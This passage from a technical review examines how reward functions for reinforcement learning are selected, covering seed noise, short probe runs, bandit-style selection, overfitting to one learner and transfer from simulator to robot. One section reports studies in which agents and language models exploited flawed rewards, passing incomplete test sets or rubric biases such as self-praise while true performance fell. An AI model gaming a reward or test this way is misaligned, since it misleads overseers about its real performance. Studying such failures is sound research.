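where $p$ is the average success rate and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the true success rates across training seeds. Increasing $n$ shrinks only the second term.

Scores for the same reward can vary widely between training runs. Wu and colleagues ran training eight times with the same reward and different seeds on FrankaCabinet, a task in which a simulated robot arm opens a cabinet. The peak success scores were 0.251, 0.026, 0.146, 0.000, 0.003, 0.602, 0.689 and 0.002. In a search that trained one policy per candidate, this reward could have looked useless or fairly good, depending on the seed. The standard deviation is 0.28, so bringing the standard error of the average down to 0.05 would take about 32 training runs.

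Few researchers have enough compute for 32 runs of every candidate. A plan that needs less is to train one policy on each candidate, keep the best three or four, and train more policies only on those. The extra runs can make up for a good candidate's unlucky first run, provided it made the shortlist.

However researchers choose the winning reward function, they need to evaluate it again before reporting its score, although this does not improve the choice itself. New test episodes remove the inflation due to lucky episodes, and new training runs also remove the inflation due to a lucky seed. Ma and colleagues, for example, trained five new policies on each final reward. In held-out selection, researchers choose with one set of seeds and report results only from another set.

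### Why a short run can give the wrong ranking

To save training time, researchers often judge candidates after a short probe run. This assumes that the early leader will also lead at the end. Zhang and colleagues use two reward functions to show how this assumption can fail. A policy trained on the first improves quickly and then levels off, while a policy trained on the second starts slowly and ends up higher. A search that stops training before the second policy overtakes the first will pick the first reward function, no matter how many test episodes it uses.

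Shaping makes this fairly likely, because bonuses help an untrained agent immediately, while a reward closer to the task may do little until the agent starts to succeed occasionally. In a very short run, there may be no real ranking to find, because none of the policies has reached the states where the rewards differ.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested probe runs of three lengths. The table shows final success rates after full training, with standard deviations across three seeds.

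| Probe length | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| 300 episodes | 67% ± 58 | 49% ± 43 |
| 500 episodes | 100% ± 1 | 40% ± 52 |
| 800 episodes | 98% ± 3 | 100% ± 0 |

On DoorKey-8×8, the low average at 300 episodes comes from one seed that failed completely. On KeyCorridor, only the longest probes gave consistent success. The researchers conclude that longer probes gave the language model less noisy results. The probes guided revisions of a single program rather than ranking a pool of programs, so they are only indirect evidence about selection.

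Three seeds are also very few for a task this variable. With the same 500-episode probes, average success across the study's separate sets of KeyCorridor runs ranged from 35% to 87%. In one test, the researchers switched off a warning that could not have appeared anyway, because it required more than 1,000 probe episodes. Average success still fell from 71% to 18%, and only the seeds and the newly written rewards can explain the drop. If half of all runs solved KeyCorridor at the default probe length, all three seeds would succeed by luck one time in eight, so the 100% at 800 episodes is encouraging but far from conclusive.

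Early results can also falsely trigger the study's warning about high reward with low success, because an agent that has learned the first steps but not the last looks much like one that only collects bonuses. When the researchers removed this warning, average success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, again with three seeds. They suspect that false alarms had led the language model to rewrite rewards that were working.

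Some searches screen candidates with even less computation. In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) design rewards for a robot that has to cross a crowd, and their first stage trains no policy. It ranks recorded journeys by simple rules that put success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions. It then scores each candidate reward by how closely its own ranking of the journeys matches this one. Later stages train small policies briefly and then full ones.

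The final reward reached 93.2% success in the harder of two test settings, compared with 86.7% for Eureka and 89.4% for a hand-designed method. Zhao and colleagues only need the low-compute tests to rank candidates roughly correctly, and the final result suggests that the tests often do. But tests on recorded journeys can only detect faults in the recorded behaviour. A reward function that gives high scores for walking in circles could pass if no recorded robot walked in circles.

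### Comparing rewards from the same partly trained policy

RHyVE, the method of Wu and colleagues, tries to find out when a comparison between rewards can be trusted. It pauses training at a checkpoint and copies the policy, the critic and the state of the learning algorithm once for each candidate reward. Each copy then trains briefly on its own candidate, and RHyVE uses the same measure of task performance to pick the best copy. Wu and colleagues call this a fork. Because all copies start from the same point, luck earlier in training can't favour one reward.

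The comparison shows only which reward helps this particular policy most over the next few hundred updates, a narrower result than training every policy from scratch would give.

Wu and colleagues repeated the forks to see how often the same candidate won. They counted a comparison as informative if the most frequent winner won at least 75% of the repeats and its lead was clearly above 0.01. The table shows the results for three candidates, here called X, Y and Z, on FrankaCabinet. Each cell gives the most frequent winner and how often it won.

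| Checkpoint | Forks of 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | X, 75% | X, 50% | X, 50% | X, 50% |
| 1,000 | Y, 100% | Z, 50% | Z, 100% (informative) | Z, 100% (informative) |
| 1,500 | Y, 75% (informative) | Y, 100% (informative) | Z, 50% | Z, 100% (informative) |
| 2,000 | Y, 50% | Y, 50% | Z, 50% | Z, 100% |

At the first checkpoint, the policy was too weak for any comparison to be informative. Longer forks gave informative results from checkpoint 1,000 onward, and shorter forks from checkpoint 1,500. This supports Wu and colleagues' main claim that rankings are unreliable while the policy is weak.

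The table also shows that at checkpoint 1,500, Y won every fork of 100 updates and Z won every fork of 400, and both results met the standard. A short test can therefore produce the same result each time it is repeated, yet a longer test can reverse it. At the last checkpoint, none of the comparisons met the standard, so reliability did not simply increase with training.

Larger pools made the ranking harder. On FrankaCabinet, the method put the best candidate first every time with pools of three or five, but only half the time with ten. The best of the ten was always ranked in the top three, which is another reason to keep a shortlist.

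### Changing the reward during training

A search can keep more than one reward if different rewards help at different stages of training. Wu and colleagues also tried a warm-up, training the policy first on a dense reward and then on one closer to the task. Training on the dense reward alone reached an average peak of only 0.013 over five seeds, so keeping only that reward would have been a bad mistake. The table gives averages over eight seeds for the other options.

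| Training | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the forks | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Switch after a warm-up of 50 epochs | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Switch after a warm-up of 100 epochs | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The short warm-up reached the highest peak success rate and kept more of it to the end of training. Its final success rate was still less than half its peak, and direct training lost about 90% of its own peak. Researchers who test only the last version of each policy would miss most of the success the policies had reached earlier.

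The evidence for a higher peak is weak. A paired test of the difference between 0.389 and 0.215 gives p = 0.305, so a gap at least this large would arise fairly often by chance. Direct training comes out ahead in 18 of the 64 possible pairs of one run from each. Extra training closes most of the gap in peak success but none of the gap in final success. Wu and colleagues also list eight other runs that appear to use the same switch at epoch 50, and their average peak is only 0.185.

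This switch came at 50, and the first informative comparison came at 1,000. If checkpoints and epochs are in the same units, as seems likely, the forks can't have shown when to make the switch either. The result is therefore better evidence for using a warm-up than for using forks to choose its length.

Wu and colleagues then checked the choice with held-out selection, picking a schedule on three of the eight seeds and reporting its results on the other five. On the three selection seeds, the warm-up averaged 0.380 and direct training 0.141, a lead of 0.239. On the other five, the averages were 0.394 and 0.259, so the lead shrank by almost half to 0.135, as expected from selection bias. All eight seeds also appear in the main comparison, so entirely new seeds would be a stricter test.

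Wu and colleagues got mixed results with rewards written by a language model, which they drew from two sources, one lightly curated and one minimally filtered. With minimal filtering, the warm-up reached an average peak of 0.639, against 0.211 for direct training, and held-out selection chose the warm-up and scored 0.800. With light curation, the average peaks were only 0.207 for the warm-up and 0.145 for direct training, and direct training did better on the selection seeds.

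Two held-out scores appear for the lightly curated source, 0.298 and 0.125. The higher one can't be right if it comes from the same runs, because five scores averaging 0.298 add up to 1.49, while all eight direct runs add up to only 1.16. If the lower figure is right, direct training looked acceptable on the three selection seeds even though the warm-up did better over all eight.

Wu and colleagues tried three rules that automatically changed the reward during training in response to recent scores, which were noisy. On this task, the rules' average peaks were between 0.051 and 0.113, worse than the 0.215 reached by training on the task-like reward throughout.

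### Choosing while the policies train

ORSO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also chooses among rewards during training, but it keeps a separate policy for each one. A mistaken choice therefore wastes some training time but leaves the other policies intact. ORSO treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. At each turn, it trains one policy for a hundredth of a normal training run and scores it by the task reward. At the end, it returns the highest-scoring policy and the reward used to train it.

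The difficulty is to give every candidate a fair trial without spending too much on the bad ones. Zhang and colleagues tried several rules, and the best on average was one called D³RB. It is based on regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible policy on the task. The rule gives each candidate a coefficient $d$, which starts at the same value for all, and the next turn goes to the candidate with the smallest value of

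$$d\,\sqrt{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of turns it has already had. At first every candidate gets about the same number of turns. When a candidate's average score is clearly too low compared with another's, after an allowance for noise, the rule doubles its $d$. Since the rule keeps the values of $d\sqrt n$ roughly equal, a candidate with twice the coefficient gets about a quarter as many turns. After a second doubling it gets about a sixteenth.

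Zhang and colleagues prove that this limits the regret from each candidate. Let $n_\star$ be the number of turns that the best candidate has had, and let $d_\star$ be its own total regret divided by $\sqrt{n_\star}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total regret from any candidate $i$ after $T$ turns is at most

$$6\,d_\star\sqrt{n_\star+1} \;+\; 5c\,\sqrt{(n_\star+1)\ln\frac{K\ln T}{\delta}},$$

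where $K$ is the pool size and $c$ is a constant. If $d_\star$ stays about the same, this limit grows only with the square root of $n_\star$. Four times as many turns then allow only about twice as much regret, so the average loss per turn falls.

The proof assumes that one candidate leads all the others in total score after any equal number of turns, and that its average score never falls. This rules out a candidate that starts slowly and overtakes its rivals later, which is the very case that makes short runs risky. Zhang and colleagues say the bound still holds when the best candidate starts slowly, but under their assumption every rival must start at least as slowly. Without the assumption, a weaker guarantee applies, under which an early period of poor performance can count against the search permanently.

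The pool also has to contain a nearly optimal reward. If the best candidate levels off $\Delta$ below the best possible policy, its regret grows by $\Delta$ every turn and $d_\star$ grows with $\sqrt{n_\star}$. The first term of the limit is then about $6\Delta n_\star$, which no longer implies any improvement per turn.

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated control tasks with pools of 4, 8 and 16 rewards written by GPT-4, and gave each search the equivalent of 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. With the equivalent of 15 runs, ORSO's policies scored 56% higher on the task reward than those from a search that trained every candidate for the same fixed time. They estimate that the simpler search would need up to eight graphics processors in parallel to match human-designed rewards as quickly as ORSO does on one. Even crude rules, such as trying every candidate briefly and then training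 only the leader, beat equal training time.

They also tested a pool of 96 rewards for a four-legged robot and later trained five policies on each to see which rewards were best. The highest average score was 10.24. The rewards ORSO had picked in different runs averaged between 9.55 and 10.24, while many others scored below 5. Missing the best candidate made little difference because several others were almost as good. The greedier selection rules did worse on average and depended more on luck in training.

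Only two of the six tasks, both with robot hands, had sparse task rewards. The other four had scores that were informative from the start, such as how far a robot had moved, so early rankings were probably easier to trust than they would be on a task like FrankaCabinet.

### Rewards that fail only after longer training

A short run can also make a reward look better than it is, because the agent may need more training before it can find and exploit a flaw in the reward.

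Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave an early systematic account of this. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated problems (traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and a video game), trained agents on them and measured the true reward separately. In one case, the designer wants short journeys but rewards a high average speed. Small neural networks controlling some of the cars learned to merge smoothly onto a motorway, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but journeys became much longer because some passengers never arrived.

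For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as networks grew, and in four of these cases it fell suddenly. The falls were hard to predict from the results for smaller networks. Checking the correlation between the flawed and true rewards would not have helped much either, because it was positive in most cases, even for agents that had learned to exploit the difference between them.

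Longer training had a similar effect in the video game, where one flawed reward penalised jerky movement too lightly. The true reward and the flawed one both rose at first, but then the true reward fell while the flawed one kept rising. The flawed reward had seemed harmless when Pan and colleagues varied only the size of the network.

More recent experiments with language models show the same pattern. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to write programs and rewarded them using an incomplete set of tests. The share of the full tests that the programs passed peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the share passed in the incomplete set rose to 0.86. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model's accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000 while its training reward rose.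 Selecting at the earlier point would have favoured both rewards.

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) is closer to a selection problem because it compares four rewards for a language-model agent that carries out computer-security tasks. The researchers tested each agent on 100 held-out runs after every 100 training steps. The agent rewarded only for success reached 88% at its best checkpoint, and the agent with a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds reached 90%. By step 1,000 the order had reversed, with the success-only agent at 83% and the bonus agent at 75%. Success on the training tasks stayed high for both.

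Some of the fall is selection bias again. If an agent's true success rate were 85% at all ten checkpoints, the best of its ten scores would still average about 90%. This bias could explain the drop from 88% to 83%, but hardly the drop from 90% to 75%. The bonus also lowered the final result by 8 points when the researchers added it to a different reward. Each of these gaps is only about 1.5 standard errors, and combined they amount to about two standard errors, so the bonus is likely but not certain to be harmful.

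No single probe length would catch every such failure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted different biases in a grading system and found that models exploited biases about tone and wording early in training and a bias towards self-praise later. *SimHack* (2026) found that a model that exploited its reward more often than other models before training could still take longer than them to reach the point of exploiting it in most attempts. The timing also depended on the order of the training tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task.

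The danger is greatest when researchers select a reward after a short run and then train a new policy on it for much longer. In the grid study, full training was six times as long as a probe run. If researchers keep the policy they tested and stop training, it can't learn new ways to exploit the reward. Otherwise, they need to measure the sparse objective and save versions of the policy throughout the full run. The best saved version then needs a new test, because it was also selected using noisy scores.

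Language models do not always learn to exploit a flawed reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models did so during training. Anyone who tested the reward only with the other six could have concluded that it was safe.

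## Rewards fitted to one learner and one simulator

A search loop tests every reward candidate in one learning context, meaning one learning algorithm, one set of settings and one environment. Researchers often use the winning reward in other contexts. They may train a larger network with it, switch to a newer algorithm, or put the trained policy on a real robot. They then assume that a reward that wins in one learning context will be good in others, which the search never tested.

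Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested that premise. They borrowed the term overfitting from machine learning, where it describes a model that fits its training examples well and new examples badly. By their definition, a reward $r_1$ is overfitted to a set of learning contexts $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ satisfies both

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_1,D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_2,D_1}}[M(\tau)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_1,D}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_2,D}}[M(\tau)].$$

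Here $M(\tau)$ is the true score of an episode $\tau$, $\pi_{r,D}$ is the policy trained on reward $r$ in the contexts $D$, and $D$ without a subscript is the wider range of contexts in which someone might use the reward. In words, $r_1$ beats $r_2$ in the contexts where the designer tested them but loses over the wider range.

For example, suppose $r_1$ leads to 90% success with the algorithm used in the search and 20% with another algorithm, while $r_2$ leads to 80% with both. The search will pick $r_1$, although $r_2$ is better on average (80% against 55%). This does no harm if nobody uses the other algorithm.

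### Rankings in the Hungry Thirsty grid

Booth and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty, a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid with episodes of only 200 steps. As before, the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. A meal prevents hunger for just one step, so the agent has to keep eating.

The true metric $M$ is again the number of steps without hunger. A reward is a list of four numbers $[a, b, c, d]$, one for each condition the agent can be in:

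| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The true metric corresponds to the reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1, which gives 6,561 combinations. They discarded rewards that obviously favour standing at the water and tested the remaining 5,196. (The rule they print would leave only 3,996, so they must have used a slightly different filter.)

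They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of every action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Each agent trained for 2,000 episodes, and its score was the number of steps it spent without hunger across all of them, which favours rewards that agents learn from quickly.

Booth and colleagues then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (the size of each update) and ranked the rewards again. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. Two of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and A2C, adjust the policy directly. A third, DDQN, is a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

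They used Kendall's tau to measure how well two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if both rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. The last column shows the approximate share of pairs in the same order, calculated from tau and ignoring ties.

| Contexts compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
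|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |

For most of these changes, the better of two rewards in the old context was also the better one in the new context little more than half the time. Reward rankings agreed most between PPO and A2C, which makes sense because the two algorithms learn in similar ways. They were also the only pair of algorithms with the same best reward, which was the true metric.

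Some of the disagreement must be noise, because with ten runs per reward, even two rankings from the same context wouldn't agree perfectly. Booth and colleagues don't report how closely such rankings agree. Changing the discount factor also changes what the agent is trained to maximise. A meal 16 steps away, the longest walk on the six-by-six grid, keeps 85% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 3% at 0.8.

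Repeated runs of individual rewards are more convincing. Over 1,000 new runs, agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 12,600 when it was 0.99. A likely reason is that an endless penalty of −1 per step adds up to −5 after discounting at 0.8, and to −100 at 0.99. If the agent's estimates start near zero, it needs far more experience at 0.99 to learn how bad its usual behaviour is.

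The gap between algorithms was also large but shrank on retesting. In the first ten runs, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward for its wide gap, so some shrinkage was likely.

### Thirty practitioners design a reward

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to solve the same task. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They could train as many agents as time allowed, and the ten whose submissions scored best on the true metric would receive a $10 bonus.

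Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

The test behind the 68% is looser than the formal definition. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all of each participant's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C, regardless of which algorithm the participant had chosen. They counted the submitted reward as overfitted if an earlier one beat it by more than 20,000 with any of the three. They did not check that the submitted reward was better with the participant's own algorithm, so a reward that was worse with every algorithm would also count.

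In a separate test that involved no learning, Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well on the true metric as a policy computed from the sparse reward. With food and water at adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With them at opposite corners, only 14 passed, so 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward whose best policy was not the one they intended.

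One of the failures was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. On a four-by-four grid, food and water can be nine steps apart. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, and earns about 0.5 per step. If it sets off for the food, it has a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of becoming thirsty on the way and must then walk back at −0.05 per step. Even a successful trip, in which it reaches the food before becoming thirsty, averages only about 0.5 per step: nine steps out at 0.5, about ten steps of eating at 1 and nine steps back at −0.05. The best policy is to stay at the water and never eat. When the walk takes only three steps, a successful trip averages about 0.7 per step, and the agent does better by eating.

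The participant who wrote this reward had warned during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Almost all (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task from the sparse reward.

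The participants' bonus depended on the true metric, but more than half still submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Selection by results can miss such a fault because it tests only what one agent did in one environment. The software placed the food and water at random for each new agent, and at most four of the twelve possible placements are at opposite corners. A reward tested once therefore had at least a two-in-three chance of being tested on an easier layout. An agent that learns slowly might also never discover that standing at the water earns more reward. Booth and colleagues don't report how well the 16 faulty rewards scored in the participants' own runs, so the study shows that selection by results can accept such rewards but not how often it does.

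### Teaching a learner and encoding a task

A reward teaches a particular learner well if training on it produces a policy with a high task score. A reward can also encode the task, which means that a policy earns more reward only by doing the task better. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* defines an aligned reward, without reference to learning, as one that ranks outcomes, including uncertain ones, in the same order as the people who care about them do.

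The sparse reward in *Door Key* encodes its task but is hard to learn from. The reward of the participant whose agent should stand at the water may work well for training in an easy layout, but it doesn't encode the task. Even rewards that encode exactly the same task can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. In a task that never ends, adding 100 to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because every policy gains the same amount per step. When *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) shifted rewards by 100, learning failed catastrophically for almost every combination of task and algorithm.

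Designers can check whether a reward encodes the task before training anything. Knox compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Suppose a reward gives +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. If the first car completes four stretches before crashing, it scores 4 − 1 = 3 and the parked car scores 0, so the reward ranks the crash higher. Knox and co-workers applied this comparison to nine published rewards for autonomous driving, and seven gave the crashing car the higher score.

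*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the same idea into a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's ranking. The measure depends on the person's stated preferences being accurate.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to specify the problem and another as a setting of the learning algorithm. Selection by the sparse objective follows this advice as long as researchers treat the winning program only as a setting. It is a mistake to read the winning program's code as a definition of the task, or to report a new agent's return under that code as its result.

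### Reusing a winner

Reward functions need to be compared again when the learning algorithm changes. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) describes the optimal reward as specific to a combination of agent and environment. The reward programs already exist, but training with them takes most of the compute, so researchers can keep the whole pool and retest only the best few with the new algorithm, along with the unshaped reward.

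The choice of reward affects some algorithms more than others. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) trained agents to choose moves in a delivery-routing problem. DDQN matched most other methods with one reward and was the worst with another, while PPO's results varied less. The suggested explanation is that DDQN chooses actions directly from its estimates of future reward, whereas PPO uses such estimates only during training.

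Some evidence suggests that rewards written by language models can still help when the learning algorithm changes. In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a language model wrote an extra reward and extra input features for the agent, and the researchers selected the best combination using an algorithm called TD3. The same combination also improved results with two other algorithms, PPO and SAC. However, part of the benefit may have come from the features, and the result doesn't show that this combination would have been the best found if the search had used PPO.

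Overfitting also affects searches that choose a reward first and then tune everything else, as Chiang and colleagues did when they froze their reward and searched for a network size. Booth and colleagues suggest that tuning the reward and the other settings together may work better, because a reward selected with one network can favour networks like it. Overfitting can also make comparisons between algorithms unfair. If researchers select a reward with their own algorithm and then train a rival on it, the rival may do worse because the reward was fitted to their algorithm. It would be fairer to select a reward separately for each algorithm, with the same number of training runs, and compare the results by the sparse objective.

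Longer training and stronger agents both bring the policy closer to the one that maximizes the reward. This helps if the reward encodes the task, but if the reward was only useful for teaching a weak learner, improvement on the task can stop or reverse, as happened with several of the flawed rewards of Pan and colleagues. A stronger agent also has fewer limits for the reward to compensate for, which weakens the reason Sorg and colleagues gave for training on anything other than the designer's goal. If an agent could find the best policy for any reward, no reward could beat the designer's own objective.

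### From the simulator to a real robot

Moving a trained policy to a robot adds another change of context. Training stays in the simulator, but the score that matters comes from the physical world. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\mathcal{T},\,R}\; F_{M^*}\big(\mathcal{A}(M, \mathcal{T}, R)\big),$$

where the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ trains a policy on reward $R$ in the simulator $M$, $\mathcal{T}$ is the range of physical conditions used in training, and $F_{M^*}$ scores the policy in the real world $M^*$. A search in the simulator can compute only $F_M$. The $2\varepsilon$ guarantee still applies to the real score if $\varepsilon$ covers the difference between $F_M$ and $F_{M^*}$, but researchers don't know that difference until they test the robot. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, observe that researchers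 rarely measure whether success in a simulator transfers.

DrEureka extends Eureka and reports a case where selecting a reward in simulation failed. The task was to make a four-legged robot walk forward at 2 metres per second. Eureka's winning reward produced a policy that did not walk at all on the real robot. The simulated score measured only how closely the robot kept to the target speed, and Ma and colleagues explain that a policy can often raise such a score by over-exerting the robot's motors or moving unnaturally. The search therefore tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

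Ma and colleagues then added a safety instruction to the prompt that asked for a steady body and smooth leg movements. They also tried domain randomisation, which varies physical quantities such as friction during training so that the policy learns to cope with different conditions. The language model proposed 16 sets of ranges for these quantities. The table gives speeds on the real robot.

| Reward | Physics during training | Speed (m/s) |
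|---|---|---|
| Eureka's winner, no safety instruction | fixed | 0.00 |
| Winner with safety instruction | fixed | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| The same reward | randomised, average of 16 sets | 1.66 ± 0.25 |
| The same reward | randomised, best of 16 sets | 1.83 ± 0.07 |
| The same reward | randomised, without guidance on workable ranges | 0.09 ± 0.36 |
| Human-written | randomised by people | 1.32 ± 0.44 |

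Both searches selected rewards by the same measure of speed, so the safety instruction changed only the candidate rewards. Without that instruction, the search produced a reward that left the robot standing still instead of walking. The reward found with the instruction nearly failed when the language model chose the randomisation without knowing which values the policy could handle. In that test, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily or dangerously that Ma and colleagues counted their speed as zero.

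Ma and colleagues could not rank the 16 good sets in simulation, because each policy had trained under its own conditions. They ran all of them on the robot instead, so the 1.83 is the best of 16 results, and the average of 1.66 is the fairer figure to compare with the human design. In a second task, a robot hand turning a cube, the best policy turned it 9.39 radians in 20 seconds and the average was 4.67, against 3.24 for the human design. They list as a limitation that they had no way to choose which policies to deploy.

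Selecting rewards in simulation worked better in a later experiment on touch. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rewards for a robot hand that rotates an object while holding it above the palm. They selected rewards by counting completed partial turns, which is close to a sparse objective. The search used training runs of 150 million steps, and the final training was more than 50 times as long. A second policy then learned to imitate the trained one using only touch and joint positions, and Field and colleagues ran this second policy unchanged on a real hand.

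They tested three of these policies, and one trained on a human-written reward, on ten household objects in six settings (three axes of rotation, each with the palm facing up or down). The last column leaves out rotation about the y-axis with the palm down.

| Reward written by | Rotations in simulation, before imitation | Rotations on the real hand | Without one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.92 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
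| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 1.37 | 1.28 |

All three generated rewards tested on the real hand beat the human one, both there and in simulation. DeepSeek's reward did best on the real hand, although it had come last of five generated rewards in simulation. Field and colleagues would have missed it if they had deployed only the simulation winner, but they included it because its policy held the object longest.

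However, this change of order depends on a single setting, in which DeepSeek's policy achieved 1.78 rotations and the others at most 0.67. Without that setting, the order on the real hand is the same as in simulation. The differences between the generated rewards are also small. The evidence therefore supports using a simulator to find a shortlist, but is too weak to show whether the simulator can pick the best reward from that shortlist.

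Other successes on hardware involved more human help. *CurricuLLM* (2024) trained a humanoid robot with generated rewards, and the real robot followed its speed commands accurately. But the researchers had added their own reward terms against rapid, jerky actions and sliding, so the result doesn't show that the generated rewards would have transferred to the real robot without them. Hand-written rewards often need such terms too. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes a commonly used simulated humanoid that learns to glide forward by shaking its joints at high frequency, which cannot work on hardware.

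Some rewards, however, work across learners and robots with little change. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) used a small, nearly identical set of human-written terms across algorithms and robots, and ran the resulting policies on real humanoids. Earlier designs often had more than 20 terms, but the researchers added a term only when it proved necessary. Using fewer terms leaves fewer ways for a reward to fit the quirks of one learner, which could explain why the same terms worked so widely, though the researchers did not test this separately.

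Some recent work on generated rewards is still tested only in simulation. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) varied friction and motor properties during training but did not include tests on a physical robot.

An easier check is to run the reward code on recordings from a real robot. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) used recordings of people steering a robot by remote control through successful and failed attempts at tasks such as picking up a cube, and checked whether each reward gave the successful attempt the higher average. Rewards that a language model wrote in one go did so about 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while rewards written with the help of a learned model of cause and effect did so 96.5% of the time. This tests whether a reward encodes the task on real data, but not whether a policy can learn from it. Like EvoNav's ranking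 of recorded journeys, it can also miss faults that no recording shows.

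## When the success measure is incomplete or missing

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on two-handed tasks that included pouring water from a kettle into a bucket. The policy scores 1 on this task if the kettle's spout comes within 0.05 units of the bucket, and 0 otherwise. The formula has no term for water, so a policy that holds the kettle upright with its spout that close to the bucket scores 1 without pouring.

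Selection by the sparse objective assumes that the sparse objective is what people want. Suppose it is only close, and a policy's real worth, $U$, differs from $J$ by at most $\delta$ for every policy in the pool. The task score then lies within $\varepsilon + \delta$ of $U$, and the earlier reasoning gives

$$U(\pi_w) \;\ge\; U(\pi_b) - 2(\varepsilon + \delta),$$

where $w$ is the candidate with the highest task score and $b$ is the one people would value most. More test episodes shrink $\varepsilon$ but leave $\delta$ unchanged.

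The gap $\delta$ can be large because the measure leaves out something people care about, or because a policy can pass the success check without doing the task. Sometimes nobody has defined a measure, so the search has nothing to maximise.

### What the measure leaves out

Ma and colleagues score a policy for their simulated humanoid by the distance it gains at each step, and the task description is only to make the humanoid run as fast as possible. Neither covers balance or how the humanoid runs. A reward term for a steady gait often reduces speed somewhat, so selection by distance tends to reject candidates that include one. The score had the same gap in the search whose winning reward left a real four-legged robot standing still.

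Ma and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference. They ran a second search in which a person watched the humanoid and commented on its running in everyday language. These comments replaced the automatic training summary, and GPT-4 wrote one new reward per round. Twenty students who had not worked on the project then watched two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained on Eureka's original best reward and one of the humanoid trained with human comments. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

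Selection by distance would have kept the faster humanoid, which also did what the task description asked. But most viewers evidently wanted something that the description didn't mention and the score didn't measure. The study compared only one pair of agents, so it doesn't show that comments reliably produce better gaits.

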